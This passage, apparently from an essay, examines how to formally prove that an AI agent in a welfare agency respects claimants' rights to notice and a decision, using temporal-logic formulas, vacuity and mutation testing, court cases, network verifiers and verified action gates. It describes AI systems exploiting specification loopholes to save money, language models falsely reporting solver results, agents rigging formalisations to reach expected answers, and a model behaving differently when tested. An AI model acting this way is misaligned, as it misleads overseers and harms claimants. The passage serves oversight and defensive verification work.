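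$$R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_k$$

For the welfare agency, the core might be that the agent never uses a claimant's recorded religion as a reason to stop her payment and never sends her diagnosis to her employer. Nobody has to settle the definition of equality or privacy before adopting such a core. It is also likely to last, because courts that reinterpret a right extend it more often than they narrow it.

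The weakness of this core is that most real disputes fall outside it. An agent with false positive rates of 20% for one group and 5% for another would satisfy the core, and so would one that used postal districts as a substitute for religion. Officials might also start to treat the proven minimum as all that the law requires. A designer could instead try to satisfy every definition at once, but when base rates are unequal, only an agent that flags nobody satisfies all the group definitions of fairness.

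**Proving the procedure.** The formula requires that an authorised official weighed the interests before the agent acted, had the claimant's reply available, and recorded reasons. Most of the predicates can be checked, and the specification can stay the same when a court changes how officials should weigh the interests. The decision also stays with someone whom the law authorises to make it and whom the claimant can challenge.

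However, an official can follow every step and still discriminate, or approve whatever the agent recommends. Review also takes time and money, so it suits a decision to stop someone's income better than thousands of small choices about which files to check first. Someone must also decide how much procedure is enough, which in the United States again requires the *Mathews* balancing test.

A legislature or regulator could fix one definition of equality, for example by requiring that false positive rates for named groups differ by no more than two percentage points. Engineers could then prove more, and claimants could rely on more, than under any other approach. The choice of definition would also be public, so people could object to it. No definition was fixed this way for the COMPAS risk scores, and courts were already using them when journalists applied one definition and the developer defended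 another.

A fixed reading will be wrong in some cases, for the reasons Hart gave, and a court may later reject it. The vendor may also end up choosing the reading by default, since someone has to put a number in the code. The specification should therefore name the person or body that chose the reading, the date, the authority they had, and the main alternatives they rejected. This record doesn't make the choice fair, but a claimant can use it to find out whom to challenge.

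The agency can combine these options. It could prove that the agent never uses recorded religion, leave it to officials to decide whether stopping a particular payment is proportionate, and apply a statutory limit on the gap between false positive rates. Compliance with the limit would be the hardest part to prove, because the gap depends on who applies for benefits and how many of them have undeclared income. The agency would probably have to measure the gap every few months instead, and suspend the flagging when the gap exceeds the limit.

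## Checking that the formula says what the right requires

Suppose an engineer has proved that the welfare agent satisfies its formula, which requires that an official decide the case before a payment stops and that the claimant have notice at least 14 days before that decision. The agent then changes a claimant's weekly payment from $200 to $0. It never issues the instruction "stop", so the predicate *stop* is never true. The formula holds and the proof is still correct, even if the claimant had no notice and no official decided the case.

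The obvious repair is to write the formula about the amount. Let *lower*(c) be true at any entry that leaves the amount payable in case c smaller than before:

$$\text{always}\;\forall c:\;\text{lower}(c) \rightarrow \text{previously once}\,\big(\text{decision}(c) \wedge \text{once}_{\geq 14}\,\text{notice}(c)\big)$$

This covers a cut to one cent as well as a cut to zero, but the agent could leave the amount at $200 and move the next payment date to 2099. A second repair would replace *lower* with a predicate that is true whenever an official's payment date passes and the full award has not reached the claimant's account. The agent could then pay $200 on Monday and take it back on Tuesday, claiming to recover an overpayment. The engineer can rule that out too. Each repair brings the formula closer to the money the claimant actually has, but relies on facts further from the agency's own software,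 such as the bank's records.

### Why an optimising system finds loopholes

Let R be the set of traces that the right permits and P the set that the formula permits. A loophole is a trace in P but not in R. How much a few loopholes matter depends on how the system chooses among the permitted traces. Suppose 1,000 ways of handling a case satisfy the formula and three of them are unlawful. An agent that chose among them at random would act unlawfully in 0.3% of cases. But if the agency trained the agent to reduce spending, its choice is closer to

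$$\underset{t \in P}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\text{savings}(t)$$

Cutting off a payment tonight saves more money than cutting it off after a notice and a 14-day wait. If the agent finds one of the three unlawful routes, it may take that route every time, even without any wish to harm anyone. This is Goodhart's law again, and the proof makes it slightly worse by blocking the direct route and leaving the others open. How far a real agent would go depends on its training and its tools. For example, an agent that can't write to the payment calendar can't postpone a payment to 2099, even if the formula allows it.

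*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), an article about specifying programs that AI writes, calls a specification sound if it accepts all correct behaviour (R ⊆ P) and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour (P ⊆ R). For a right, the set of correct behaviours R has no formal definition, so nobody can prove that a formula is sound or complete. People can only sample R and compare the samples with the formula.

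### Vacuity checking

The original formula begins "if a payment stops", so it is true of any system in which payments never stop. A statement that is true for such a reason is called vacuous. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chips, gives the common example that "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds in any system where nobody sends a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) calls vacuity a major practical problem, because a system can pass verification without meeting the intended requirement.

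To check for vacuity, the engineer replaces part of the formula with "false" and runs the verifier again. Replacing everything after the arrow gives

$$\text{always}\;\forall c:\;\text{stop}(c) \rightarrow \text{false}$$

which means that no payment ever stops. If the system satisfies even this, the notice and the decision played no part in the original proof. An agent that sets every payment to zero does satisfy it, so the check exposes the first loophole. However, if the agent properly stops a single payment and zeroes all the others, the stricter formula is false and the check finds nothing wrong.

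A formula can also contain a part that makes no difference in any system. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a way to detect such parts in formulas with time limits. In its example, a vehicle must either exceed a speed of 100 soon or exceed 80 a little later. The 100 is redundant, because any speed above 100 is also above 80. The same check would flag the welfare rule's 28-day wait as redundant if an engineer joined it to the five-day wait with a plain "or".

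According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checking is now standard in commercial verification tools, but nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written gates engineers put around AI agents. In a study of containment verification, which aims to prove that software keeps an AI agent within limits, other checks missed an empty specification.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether the formula rules out a sample of unlawful behaviors. An engineer takes software that handles cases properly, introduces one fault at a time, and runs the verifier on each faulty variant (a "mutant"). If the proof fails, the formula rules out that fault. If the proof still succeeds, the formula may be too weak.

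Suppose the agency's correct software sends reasons with every notice, shows the official the claimant's reply, and requires approval of each particular reduction. The table shows the results of testing the formula with *lower* on 12 variants.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| The gate doesn't check for a notice | Caught |
| The gate requires only 13 days | Caught |
| The gate counts the 14 days up to the reduction, not the decision | Caught |
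| The gate accepts a decision about another claimant | Caught |
| The gate accepts a decision made after the reduction | Caught |
| A year-end batch job bypasses the gate | Caught |
| The software postpones the next payment by a year | Missed |
| The notice contains no reasons | Missed |
| The gate accepts a decision to keep paying | Missed |
| One decision justifies any number of later reductions | Missed |
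| The official never sees the claimant's reply | Missed |
| The gate checks for the decision before the notice, not after it | Harmless |

The last variant behaves exactly like the original, so no formula should reject it. The formula catches six of the 11 real faults, or 55%. It misses the ninth because the predicate *decision* doesn't state what the official decided. Under the formula, a ruling in a claimant's favour therefore makes it lawful to cut her payment.

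The engineer can strengthen the formula until it catches all 11 variants, but they include only faults that somebody thought of. None of them has, for example, a letter in a language the claimant can't read or an official who approves 300 cases in ten minutes.

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) automated the method for Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. They generated 118,458 variants of 794 programs, and the average program's specification caught 82% of its variants. They then examined 284 of the uncaught variants, from 24 files, by hand. Of these, 77 revealed a weak specification, 157 were harmless, and 50 were unclear. The 77 came from five weak specifications, so about one file in five had one. The examination took one person eight hours, and an agency could easily spend that long on a rule that decides whether people can pay their rent.

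Engineers can also write the variants themselves. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes how one programmer wrote 32 faulty versions of a program and checked that the prover rejected each one. This tested both the prover and the specification.

Experts can miss a serious weakness in a specification if they only read it. Lahiri gives the example of a program that should return the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated its specification "strong", but it required only that every element in the result be in both lists and that there be no duplicates, so an empty result always satisfied it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed this by requiring every common element to appear. A rule that "every reason in the letter must be true" has the same flaw, since a letter with no reasons complies.

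### Decided cases as tests

Court judgments provide samples from both sides, because authorities win some cases and lose others. An engineer can translate the facts of each case into a trace and compare the formula's result with the court's. The table does this for five US Supreme Court decisions on due process. Three concerned a car, some cash and a house respectively, so the engineer has to replace the property with a welfare payment. The table assumes that an official decided each case and that the authority waited 14 days, except in *Goldberg*, where recipients had seven.

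| Case | What the authority did | Court | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) | Stopped welfare without first holding a hearing | Unlawful | Violation |
| *Robinson v. Hanrahan* (1972) | Posted notice to a man's home while holding him in jail | Unlawful | Conforms |
| *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) | Stopped disability benefits without first holding a hearing | Lawful | Conforms |
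| *Dusenbery v. United States* (2002) | Sent notice by certified mail to the prison where a man was held | Lawful | Conforms |
| *Jones v. Flowers* (2006) | Sold a man's house after the post returned its letters to him unclaimed | Unlawful | Conforms |

The formula matches the Court's result in three of five cases, but one of those matches is accidental. The formula rejects New York's procedure in *Goldberg* because seven days' notice is less than 14, whereas the Court objected to the missing hearing. With 14 days' notice, the formula would accept the procedure. A tester should therefore vary the facts that didn't matter to the court and check that the result stays the same.

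*Goldberg* and *Mathews* also show that the formula lacks a predicate for financial need. Once the notice periods match, the formula cannot distinguish the two traces, yet the Court decided the cases differently. A formula that mentions only notices, decisions and stopped payments cannot get both right. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that translates written requirements into temporal logic, had a similar problem with driving law, where missing vocabulary was its main limitation.

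If the engineer repairs the formula until it agrees with all five cases, those cases can no longer show whether it works on others. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, avoided this problem when they used language models to translate American tax forms into programs. They used one set of completed tax returns to find and repair errors, and kept a separate set, written by accountants, for the final test. Programs written in a single pass got between 0% and 95% of the test returns right, depending on the model. After repair, GPT-6's programs got 100% right, while the other models' scores ranged from 0% to 95%. These percentages fit a test on 40 returns better than the stated 51, so the exact values are uncertain. Han and colleagues also caution that agreement on a finite set of returns doesn't establish agreement on every possible one.

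Tax forms suit this method unusually well because every box has one correct value. Court judgments on due process are fewer, they over-represent people who found a lawyer, and none involves an AI agent that postpones a payment to 2099.

### Independent formalisation

Another check is to have two teams independently write formulas from the same legal text. A solver then searches for a trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects. Suppose team A counts the 14 days from when the agency sends the notice, and team B from when it arrives. The solver might return this trace: notice sent on 1 March, letter delivered on 4 March, official's decision on 16 March, payment stopped on 17 March. Team A's formula accepts the trace because the decision came 15 days after the notice was sent, while team B's rejects it because the decision came only 12 days after delivery. The agency can then ask a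 lawyer which date starts the 14 days, and the lawyer can answer without reading either formula.

Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently from one specification. Multiple programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. If two teams of engineers both take "notice" to mean "letter sent", their formulas will agree, but neither will meet the requirement in *Jones v. Flowers*.

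In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) replaced both teams with a language model. The model turns a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and formalises that English again. A solver then compares the two formulas. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, the formulas initially agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. One of the researchers then judged 25 of the original formulas without seeing the solver's results. One of the 14 that had passed the comparison had a detail wrong, as did three of the 11 that had failed. Eight of the 11 failures were therefore false alarms, and the sample is so small that the difference in error rates could be chance. The method also can't detect a condition that the first formula omits, because the English translation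 omits it as well. Two human teams avoid this problem because both start from the statute.

The English translation can also help a human reviewer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) divides a policy into numbered requirements and checks that each requirement has a rule and that the rule is faithful to it. To test faithfulness, a language model describes the rule in English without seeing the original text. A welfare agency could ask a lawyer to describe its rules in the same way, because someone who already knows a formula's intended meaning may well read that meaning into it.

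People also disagree about what a legal text implies before anyone formalises it. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether clauses in confidentiality agreements strictly imply a given statement, contradict it, or do neither. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the examples. When the researchers corrected an existing dataset to this strict standard, 89 of the 109 labels they changed became "neither", because the original answer had relied on an assumption that the contract didn't state. Five language models then translated the examples into logic for a solver. Their accuracy ranged from 42.1% to 74.5%, compared with 48% for always answering "neither". Some translations added obligations that the contract never mentioned.

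The models also sometimes reported a conclusion as if they had run the solver, when the solver gave a different answer. This happened in 15.3% of cases for one model and 52.5% for another. An agency should therefore run the solver itself rather than accept an AI reviewer's statement that the formula passed.

### AI agents and human reviewers on the GDPR

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (April 2026), Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues had AI agents formalise articles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and had people check the results. One agent wrote a short story about a concrete situation, ending in a yes-or-no legal question. It also wrote a formal rule with conditions and exceptions, and a list of facts from the story. Ordinary software applied the rule to the facts to answer the question. Four other agents then scored the story,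 the form of the rule, the logic and the law from 0 to 100, and the first agent revised its work until the average passed 70.

In total, 400 samples passed. Six annotators selected 120 that seemed clear, sorted them into good and bad, and gave them to a legal expert for a second review. The study doesn't report how many were bad, so it gives no error rate. A rate based on these samples would probably have been too low, since the annotators chose the clearest ones. Averaging the scores is also a weakness, because a sample with 95 on three scores and 10 for legal accuracy would still pass.

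The agents did well when a right depended on a list of explicit conditions. For example, they correctly formalised a customer's right under Article 20 to take her data to a competitor. The human reviewers found serious errors in rules that were logically consistent and had passed every automatic check. These errors fell into recognisable groups.

For absolute rights, the rules tended to weigh interests that the law forbids weighing. They also made narrow exceptions too broad. In one story, a factory hired a health provider to examine its workers, and the factory's personnel department then asked for the workers' anxiety scores and medication. A medical exception allowed the provider to process this data, but the formal rule applied the exception to the whole programme, which let the employer have the data too. Duties breached by omission caused trouble because the lists of facts left out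 things that hadn't happened. If the welfare agency doesn't tell a claimant about her right to appeal, the log has no entry for it, so the formula has to require an entry showing that she was told.

The reviewers also found the opposite error, in which a rule denied a right that existed. One rule gave people the Article 20 right only if they had proved their identity. In law, a company may check a person's identity before it sends the data, but the person already has the right before that check.

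Nguyen and colleagues mention in passing that agents sometimes manipulated the formalisation to get the expected answer. For example, the agent that listed the facts could produce a "no" by listing none. They don't say how often this happened, but it means that Goodhart's law can affect the checks as well as the system under test.

### Asking people about cases

Few lawyers or claimants can read temporal logic, but most can judge an example. Lahiri calls the translation of what someone wants into checkable specifications "intent formalisation". These specifications range from a few tests to a complete formal description. He argues that validating the specification is the main difficulty, because only the user knows what they meant.

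One system he describes, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which they differ, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the approach suits rights well. Someone who advises claimants could answer a question like "The post returned the letter unopened. May the payment stop?", and each answer would rule out some candidate formulas.

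Lahiri's account assumes that the user's intentions are the ones that count. When the formula expresses a right, the obvious user is the agency that pays for the software and describes what it should do, but the right exists to restrain that agency. If the agency answered all the questions, the formula could match what the agency would like the right to mean rather than what the right requires.

### Who may approve the formula

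The developer understands the formula best but has the weakest claim to approve it. It has no legal authority over what the right means, and it has an incentive to prefer a weaker formula, which is easier to prove and annoys its customer less.

For rights that it created by statute, a legislature has the authority to approve a formula directly or let a regulator do so, much as American regulators defined "timely" and "adequate" notice for welfare hearings. If the law states that the formula prevails over the prose, there is no longer a gap between formula and statute. This doesn't work for constitutional rights or human-rights treaties, because they bind the legislature too, and a parliament that could define "fair hearing" as it liked could remove the right.

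Courts usually make the final decision on those rights, but they are poorly suited to approving a formula in advance. US federal courts decide actual disputes and don't give advisory opinions. Some other courts can give them, such as the Supreme Court of Canada when the government refers a question to it. Even then, a court could realistically rule only on the questions put to it, and a formula also covers cases that nobody involved has imagined.

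Affected people often know things that officials don't, such as how late the letters arrive. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" favours collective deliberation over what risks to accept, and ARIA, a British research agency, funds work on eliciting specifications. But a majority of claimants can't consent on behalf of the rest. Even if 95% of them preferred faster payments to a right of appeal, the other 5% would still have the right to appeal.

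Wang and colleagues suggest a more limited role for lawyers, in which a solver would find the smallest set of unstated assumptions that would change the answer and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. This would save a lot of reading, but a lawyer's opinion is still non-binding advice.

The most defensible arrangement is probably for a regulator to publish the formula, with an English translation and the test cases, before approving it. Claimants and their advisers could then submit cases that the formula gets wrong, and the regulator would have to answer them. Courts could still reject the formula in any case before them. This would be slow, and it would give a regulator that sides with the agency a lot of influence. But someone other than the developer would be responsible for the choice of formula, and a claimant could challenge it.

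### When a court changes the reading of a right

Suppose an engineer formalised American notice requirements in 2005 and counted notice as given once the authority had posted a letter. In 2006, *Jones v. Flowers* held that an authority whose letter comes back unclaimed must take further reasonable steps to notify the owner, if practicable, before selling the house. The engineer's proof would still have been valid, but it would no longer have shown that the system gave people the notice they were entitled to.

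How much work follows depends on how the old formula φ relates to the new one, φ′. If every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies φ′, the old proof carries over:

$$S \parallel E \models \varphi \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi \rightarrow \varphi' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S \parallel E \models \varphi'$$

This would happen if a court reduced the required notice from 14 days to 10, because a system that always waits 14 days also waits 10. If the new reading is stricter, as in *Jones*, the engineer needs a new proof and probably new software. Until both are ready, the action gate should refuse every reduction that depends on the outdated part of the formula and leave those cases to officials. The agency will pay some people too much, but otherwise it would be running a system that provably follows a rule the court has rejected. To find the outdated part quickly, the engineer needs a record linking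 each clause of the formula to the statute or judgment behind it.

Some past decisions may need correcting too. In the United States, a new reading of federal law generally applies to cases still open, even if the disputed events happened before the ruling. The agency could run the new formula over its old logs to find the affected claimants, but only if the logs recorded returned letters, which nobody had a reason to require under the old formula. The engineer should also add the new judgment to the test cases and remove any older ones it overrules, because a correct formula could fail them.

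## Choosing what the proof covers: the neural network or the software around it

Once the welfare agency has a formula it trusts, it has to choose the system S that the proof will cover. It could choose the neural network, which reads the case files and decides what to do, or the action gate, the ordinary software between the network and the payments. A proof about the network could establish more, including how the agent treats a claimant's file before it acts on her payments. A proof about the gate is far easier to produce and is enough for the rule on notice and decisions.

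### How verifiers bound a network's output

A neural network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. One of the most common nonlinear functions is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A network verifier takes a set of inputs, usually defined by a range for each input value, and computes limits that the output cannot exceed for any input in the set.

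Suppose a tiny network scores claimants from two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. The agency wants to prove that the score never reaches 1.5.

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 + h_2$$

The simplest method computes a range for each step from the ranges before it. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose, because the method doesn't account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive.

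The verifier can recover that fact by splitting the problem into cases. If a ≥ b, then h₂ is zero, and if a < b, then h₁ is zero. The score is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds for every input. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tighter bounds usually settle many cases at once, though no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

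*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest between these tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, replaces plain ranges with linear formulas in the inputs because the formulas preserve more information. It then splits the problem into cases. A tool gains 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

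Many of the contest's properties concern robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Others require monotonicity (a larger input never gives a smaller output) or an output within a set range. If a small network computes its risk scores, a welfare agency could use monotonicity to prove that a claimant never gets a higher score for answering its letters sooner. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four groups of networks.

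| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Make predictions for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort photographs into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

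The sentence classifiers have the closest connection to a right. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and one of the classifiers is meant to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. For each question, researchers generated rewordings, used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the lists. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

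The largest network in the contest was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its 18 test properties allowed only a single pixel to change. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many. The gap is wider for networks that use attention, as language models do. The contest's two attention-based image classifiers had 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers had cut them to two or three layers to make verification easier, and the classifiers labelled only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

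Researchers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe one that labelled 83.5% of test photographs correctly, but for only 66.0% could the verifier α,β-CROWN prove that the network would still give the correct label after tiny changes to the photograph. They list six such networks, and for the hardest to verify, one attempt in seven timed out after 1,000 seconds.

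The verifiers can be wrong. The contest's organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The contest doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a small independent checker could confirm, so anyone relying on a result must trust the whole verifier.

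Even with unlimited computing power, the welfare rule would be awkward to state as a property of the network. The agency would have to show that no possible case file without a valid decision leads the network to lower the payment. If a file can contain 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^500,000 possible files. Those without a valid decision can't be defined by a simple range for each input value. The agency would also need a new proof whenever the developer updated the network.

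Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing some networks with ordinary software that people can verify. An AI system could write this software directly, or researchers could extract it from a trained network. This approach would suit comparing declared income with tax records, but it would be much harder to use for reading a claimant's handwritten reply.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Critics sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as a reason why nobody can verify an advanced AI system. The theorem covers any property of program behavior that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

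No checker can always determine whether a program ever stops a welfare payment without a decision. For any program P that has no access to payments, a programmer could write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, stops a payment without a decision. The new program would break the rule exactly when P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

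Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving a property of a particular program. It concerns checkers that must answer correctly for every program. A useful checker can sometimes answer "unknown", or accept only programs in a restricted form, such as those without unlimited loops. A single pass through a neural network has no unlimited loops and finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in principle try them all. The obstacle is the amount of computation this would take, not Rice's theorem. The theorem is more relevant to agents that can write and run programs.

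Engineers can also design the system so that they don't have to answer the undecidable question. If the new program has to go through an action gate, the gate blocks the unlawful stop whether or not P finishes.

### Bounds on how often a language model fails

For the text that a language model writes, researchers can at least bound how often it fails. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, mention several such methods. One, C³LLM, tests conversations with multiple turns and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical range for an unknown rate. Suppose the agency checks n randomly chosen letters and finds none that mislead the claimant. At 95% confidence, the upper bound p on the failure rate satisfies

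$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Checking 3,000 letters and finding none misleading gives a bound of 0.1%. If the agency sends two million letters a year, up to 2,000 could still be misleading. To reduce the bound to one in a million, somebody would have to read three million letters and find nothing wrong. The bound assumes that future letters resemble the sample, which is false if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

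BEAVER, another of the methods, calculates bounds on the probability of a violation instead of sampling outputs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so software can explore the possible continuations of a prompt and add up their probabilities. For example, it might find that 95% of the probability belongs to acceptable outputs and 1% to violations, with 4% still unexplored. The chance of a violation then lies between 1% and 5%. This works for constraints where later text cannot undo a violation, such as never printing a claimant's bank details. But the result covers only the prompts that the researchers examined. The method also requires a program that can recognise violations, and nobody has one that reliably recognises a misleading letter.

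### Verifier levels

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. The placements in the right-hand column are approximate.

| Level | What the verifier does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provides no quantitative guarantee | The developer promises that the agent is reliable |
| 1–2 | Runs improvised tests (1) or a standard set (2) | Officials try the agent on 50 old cases |
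| 3 | Fills in test templates at random | Random case files, with a Clopper–Pearson bound on failures |
| 4–5 | Searches for failures using outputs (4) or internal states too (5) | A program rewrites a case file until the agent requests an unlawful stop |
| 6–7 | Would cover every input if it ran forever; level 7 looks first where failures seem likely | An endless search through possible case files |
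| 8 | Also shows how much remains uncovered after a finite time | The same search, with a bound on what it has missed |
| 9 | Computes a sound bound on the chance of failure, or proves that it is zero | α,β-CROWN on a small network; BEAVER on a fixed prompt; a machine-checked proof of the gate |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof that people can read and check | A short induction proof for a simple gate |

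A proof can reach a high level while covering little. α,β-CROWN can provide a level 9 guarantee for a sentence classifier with 128 hidden neurons, but claimants might benefit more from a good level 3 test of the whole agent. With the gate, the agency can have a level 9 guarantee for a property that claimants care about.

### Proving a gate when the AI may do anything

The proof about the gate doesn't describe the network. In the general claim S ∥ E ⊨ φ, S is the gate, and the AI is part of the environment E, along with the claimants and the post. The engineer can model the AI, like the claimants, as able to do anything.

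Languages for writing verified programs have a standard device for this. The engineer declares a procedure without any code inside it, and the verifier assumes that it may return any value of the declared type. Moon and Varshney call an AI modelled this way a "havoc oracle". Let A be the set of all actions that the AI can request, and let I be a set of states that includes the starting state. The verifier has to prove that every possible step satisfies

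$$\forall s \in I\;\;\forall a \in A:\quad s \xrightarrow{\;a,\,e\;} s' \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi(s,a,e,s') \wedge s' \in I$$

Here the AI requests action a in state s, the gate produces event e in the outside world, and the system moves to state s′. Π is the policy. For the welfare agency, Π says that e may lower the payment in case c only if s already contains a decision in c that an official made at least 14 days after notice.

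Because the formula covers every a in A, the software would refuse every unlawful reduction the AI requested, whether the AI was honest, confused or malicious. The agency could also replace the model with a newer one without redoing the proof.

The strength of the guarantee depends on which actions A contains. If the agent can request only "send this letter", "ask for this document", "refer this case" and "lower this payment", the gate can check each request properly. If A also contains "run this database command", the gate would have to determine what an arbitrary command does. Moon and Varshney warn that an action this general limits the guarantee to what can be guaranteed about the action itself.

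### A theorem and a test on PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney prove a general theorem about such gates. It compares a simple model M, which states the safety rules, with a more detailed model of the software. Both receive the same actions from the AI. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. M obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The two models start in matching states.
3. Whenever the software takes a step in response to an action, M can take a matching step in response to the same action, and the two models end in matching states.
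4. If M's step obeys its policy, the software's matching step obeys the software's policy.

These assumptions imply that every step of the software obeys its policy, for any AI. By the second and third assumptions, every run of the software has a matching run of M with the same actions, built up one step at a time. By the first assumption, every step of M's run is safe, and by the fourth, so is every step of the software's run. Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, checked a version of this argument for a real framework.

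The framework was PocketFlow, which developers use to connect language models to tools. It is unusually small, about 100 lines of code, and its interface in the study allowed four kinds of action. The policy let an agent read files only inside one folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications, the models of the software and the proofs, and Dafny checked the proofs. The study covered two agents in four runs. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's workflow, and the language models used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run.

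An AI that writes both a specification and its proof may write a specification that merely describes the existing code. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the language model while it wrote the safety property. They also required each specification to be valid Dafny, and required Dafny to reject two deliberately broken versions of the proof, one with its main content missing and one with a plausible modelling error.

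The researchers repeated the runs with the code visible to see what hiding it had achieved. One of the two agents searched a collection of documents and was allowed to read only those on an approved list. The template for the safety property had a field for tool calls but none for documents. With the code hidden, the language model treated each document as a tool, so the property still required every document the agent read to be on the approved list. With the code visible, the model distinguished documents from tools and left the list of tool calls empty. The property then required approval for every item on an empty list, so it was true no matter what the agent read.

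This specification passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. The vacuity check had examined the proof's general structure but not each safety requirement separately. The welfare agency could have the same problem if the formula covered a list of reductions while the software recorded them in a different table. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list in the property is non-empty in at least one reachable state. Both specifications had passed every check, so they found the fault only by comparing the two.

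The study is encouraging but small. A framework with dozens of action types would need more proof cases, and nobody yet knows how well the method would scale. Some of the study's claims are also too broad. One is that no method acting on the AI itself can provide a universal guarantee, but α,β-CROWN does so for small networks and limited sets of inputs.

### Cedar and VeriGuard

Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what. Amazon released it in 2023 for ordinary software, and the same kind of rule can control the actions of an AI agent. The welfare rule might look like this:

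```
permit (principal, action == Action::"lowerPayment", resource)
when {
  resource.decisionRecorded &&
  resource.daysFromNoticeToDecision >= 14
};
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. Its designers left out loops so that a solver could answer questions about every possible request, such as whether any combination of the agency's rules would permit a reduction without a decision. Its engineers also proved properties of a model of the procedure that applies the rules, including that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. They test the production code against this model with many random inputs.

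The agency still has to write its rules carefully, because Cedar ignores a rule if missing information causes an error in it. Suppose the agency permitted all reductions and added a rule forbidding those without a decision. If the decision field were missing, Cedar would ignore the prohibition and allow the reduction. With the condition in the "permit" rule, as above, the same error leads to a refusal. Cedar can detect many such errors in advance if the agency describes its data accurately.

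Cedar also evaluates one request at a time and keeps no history. Other software has to calculate the number of days between notice and decision, and a proof about the rules doesn't cover that calculation.

VeriGuard, which Lesly Miculicich and colleagues described in 2025, creates a policy for a particular task. A language model clarifies what the user wants, then writes a specification and a program that checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. A verifier tests whether the program meets the specification, and the language model revises the program if it doesn't. VeriGuard needs less work from experts than Cedar, but it gives a language model considerable influence over the specification, and the user would again be the agency that the rule restrains.

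The three approaches verify different parts of the enforcement process. VeriGuard's proof covers the program that checks actions, while Cedar's proofs cover the rules and the procedure that applies them. Moon and Varshney prove that the surrounding framework lets through nothing that breaks the policy. A Cedar rule protects people only if the framework consults it, and even a verified framework can enforce a bad rule.

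### What the gate can do for a claimant

Suppose the agency gives its agent the narrow interface with four actions and proves that the gate enforces the formula. The agent then can't lower a payment unless the record contains an official's decision and a notice sent early enough. This holds even if someone hides instructions for the agent in a scanned letter, or if the agent infers from its training that the agency wants to save money above all else.

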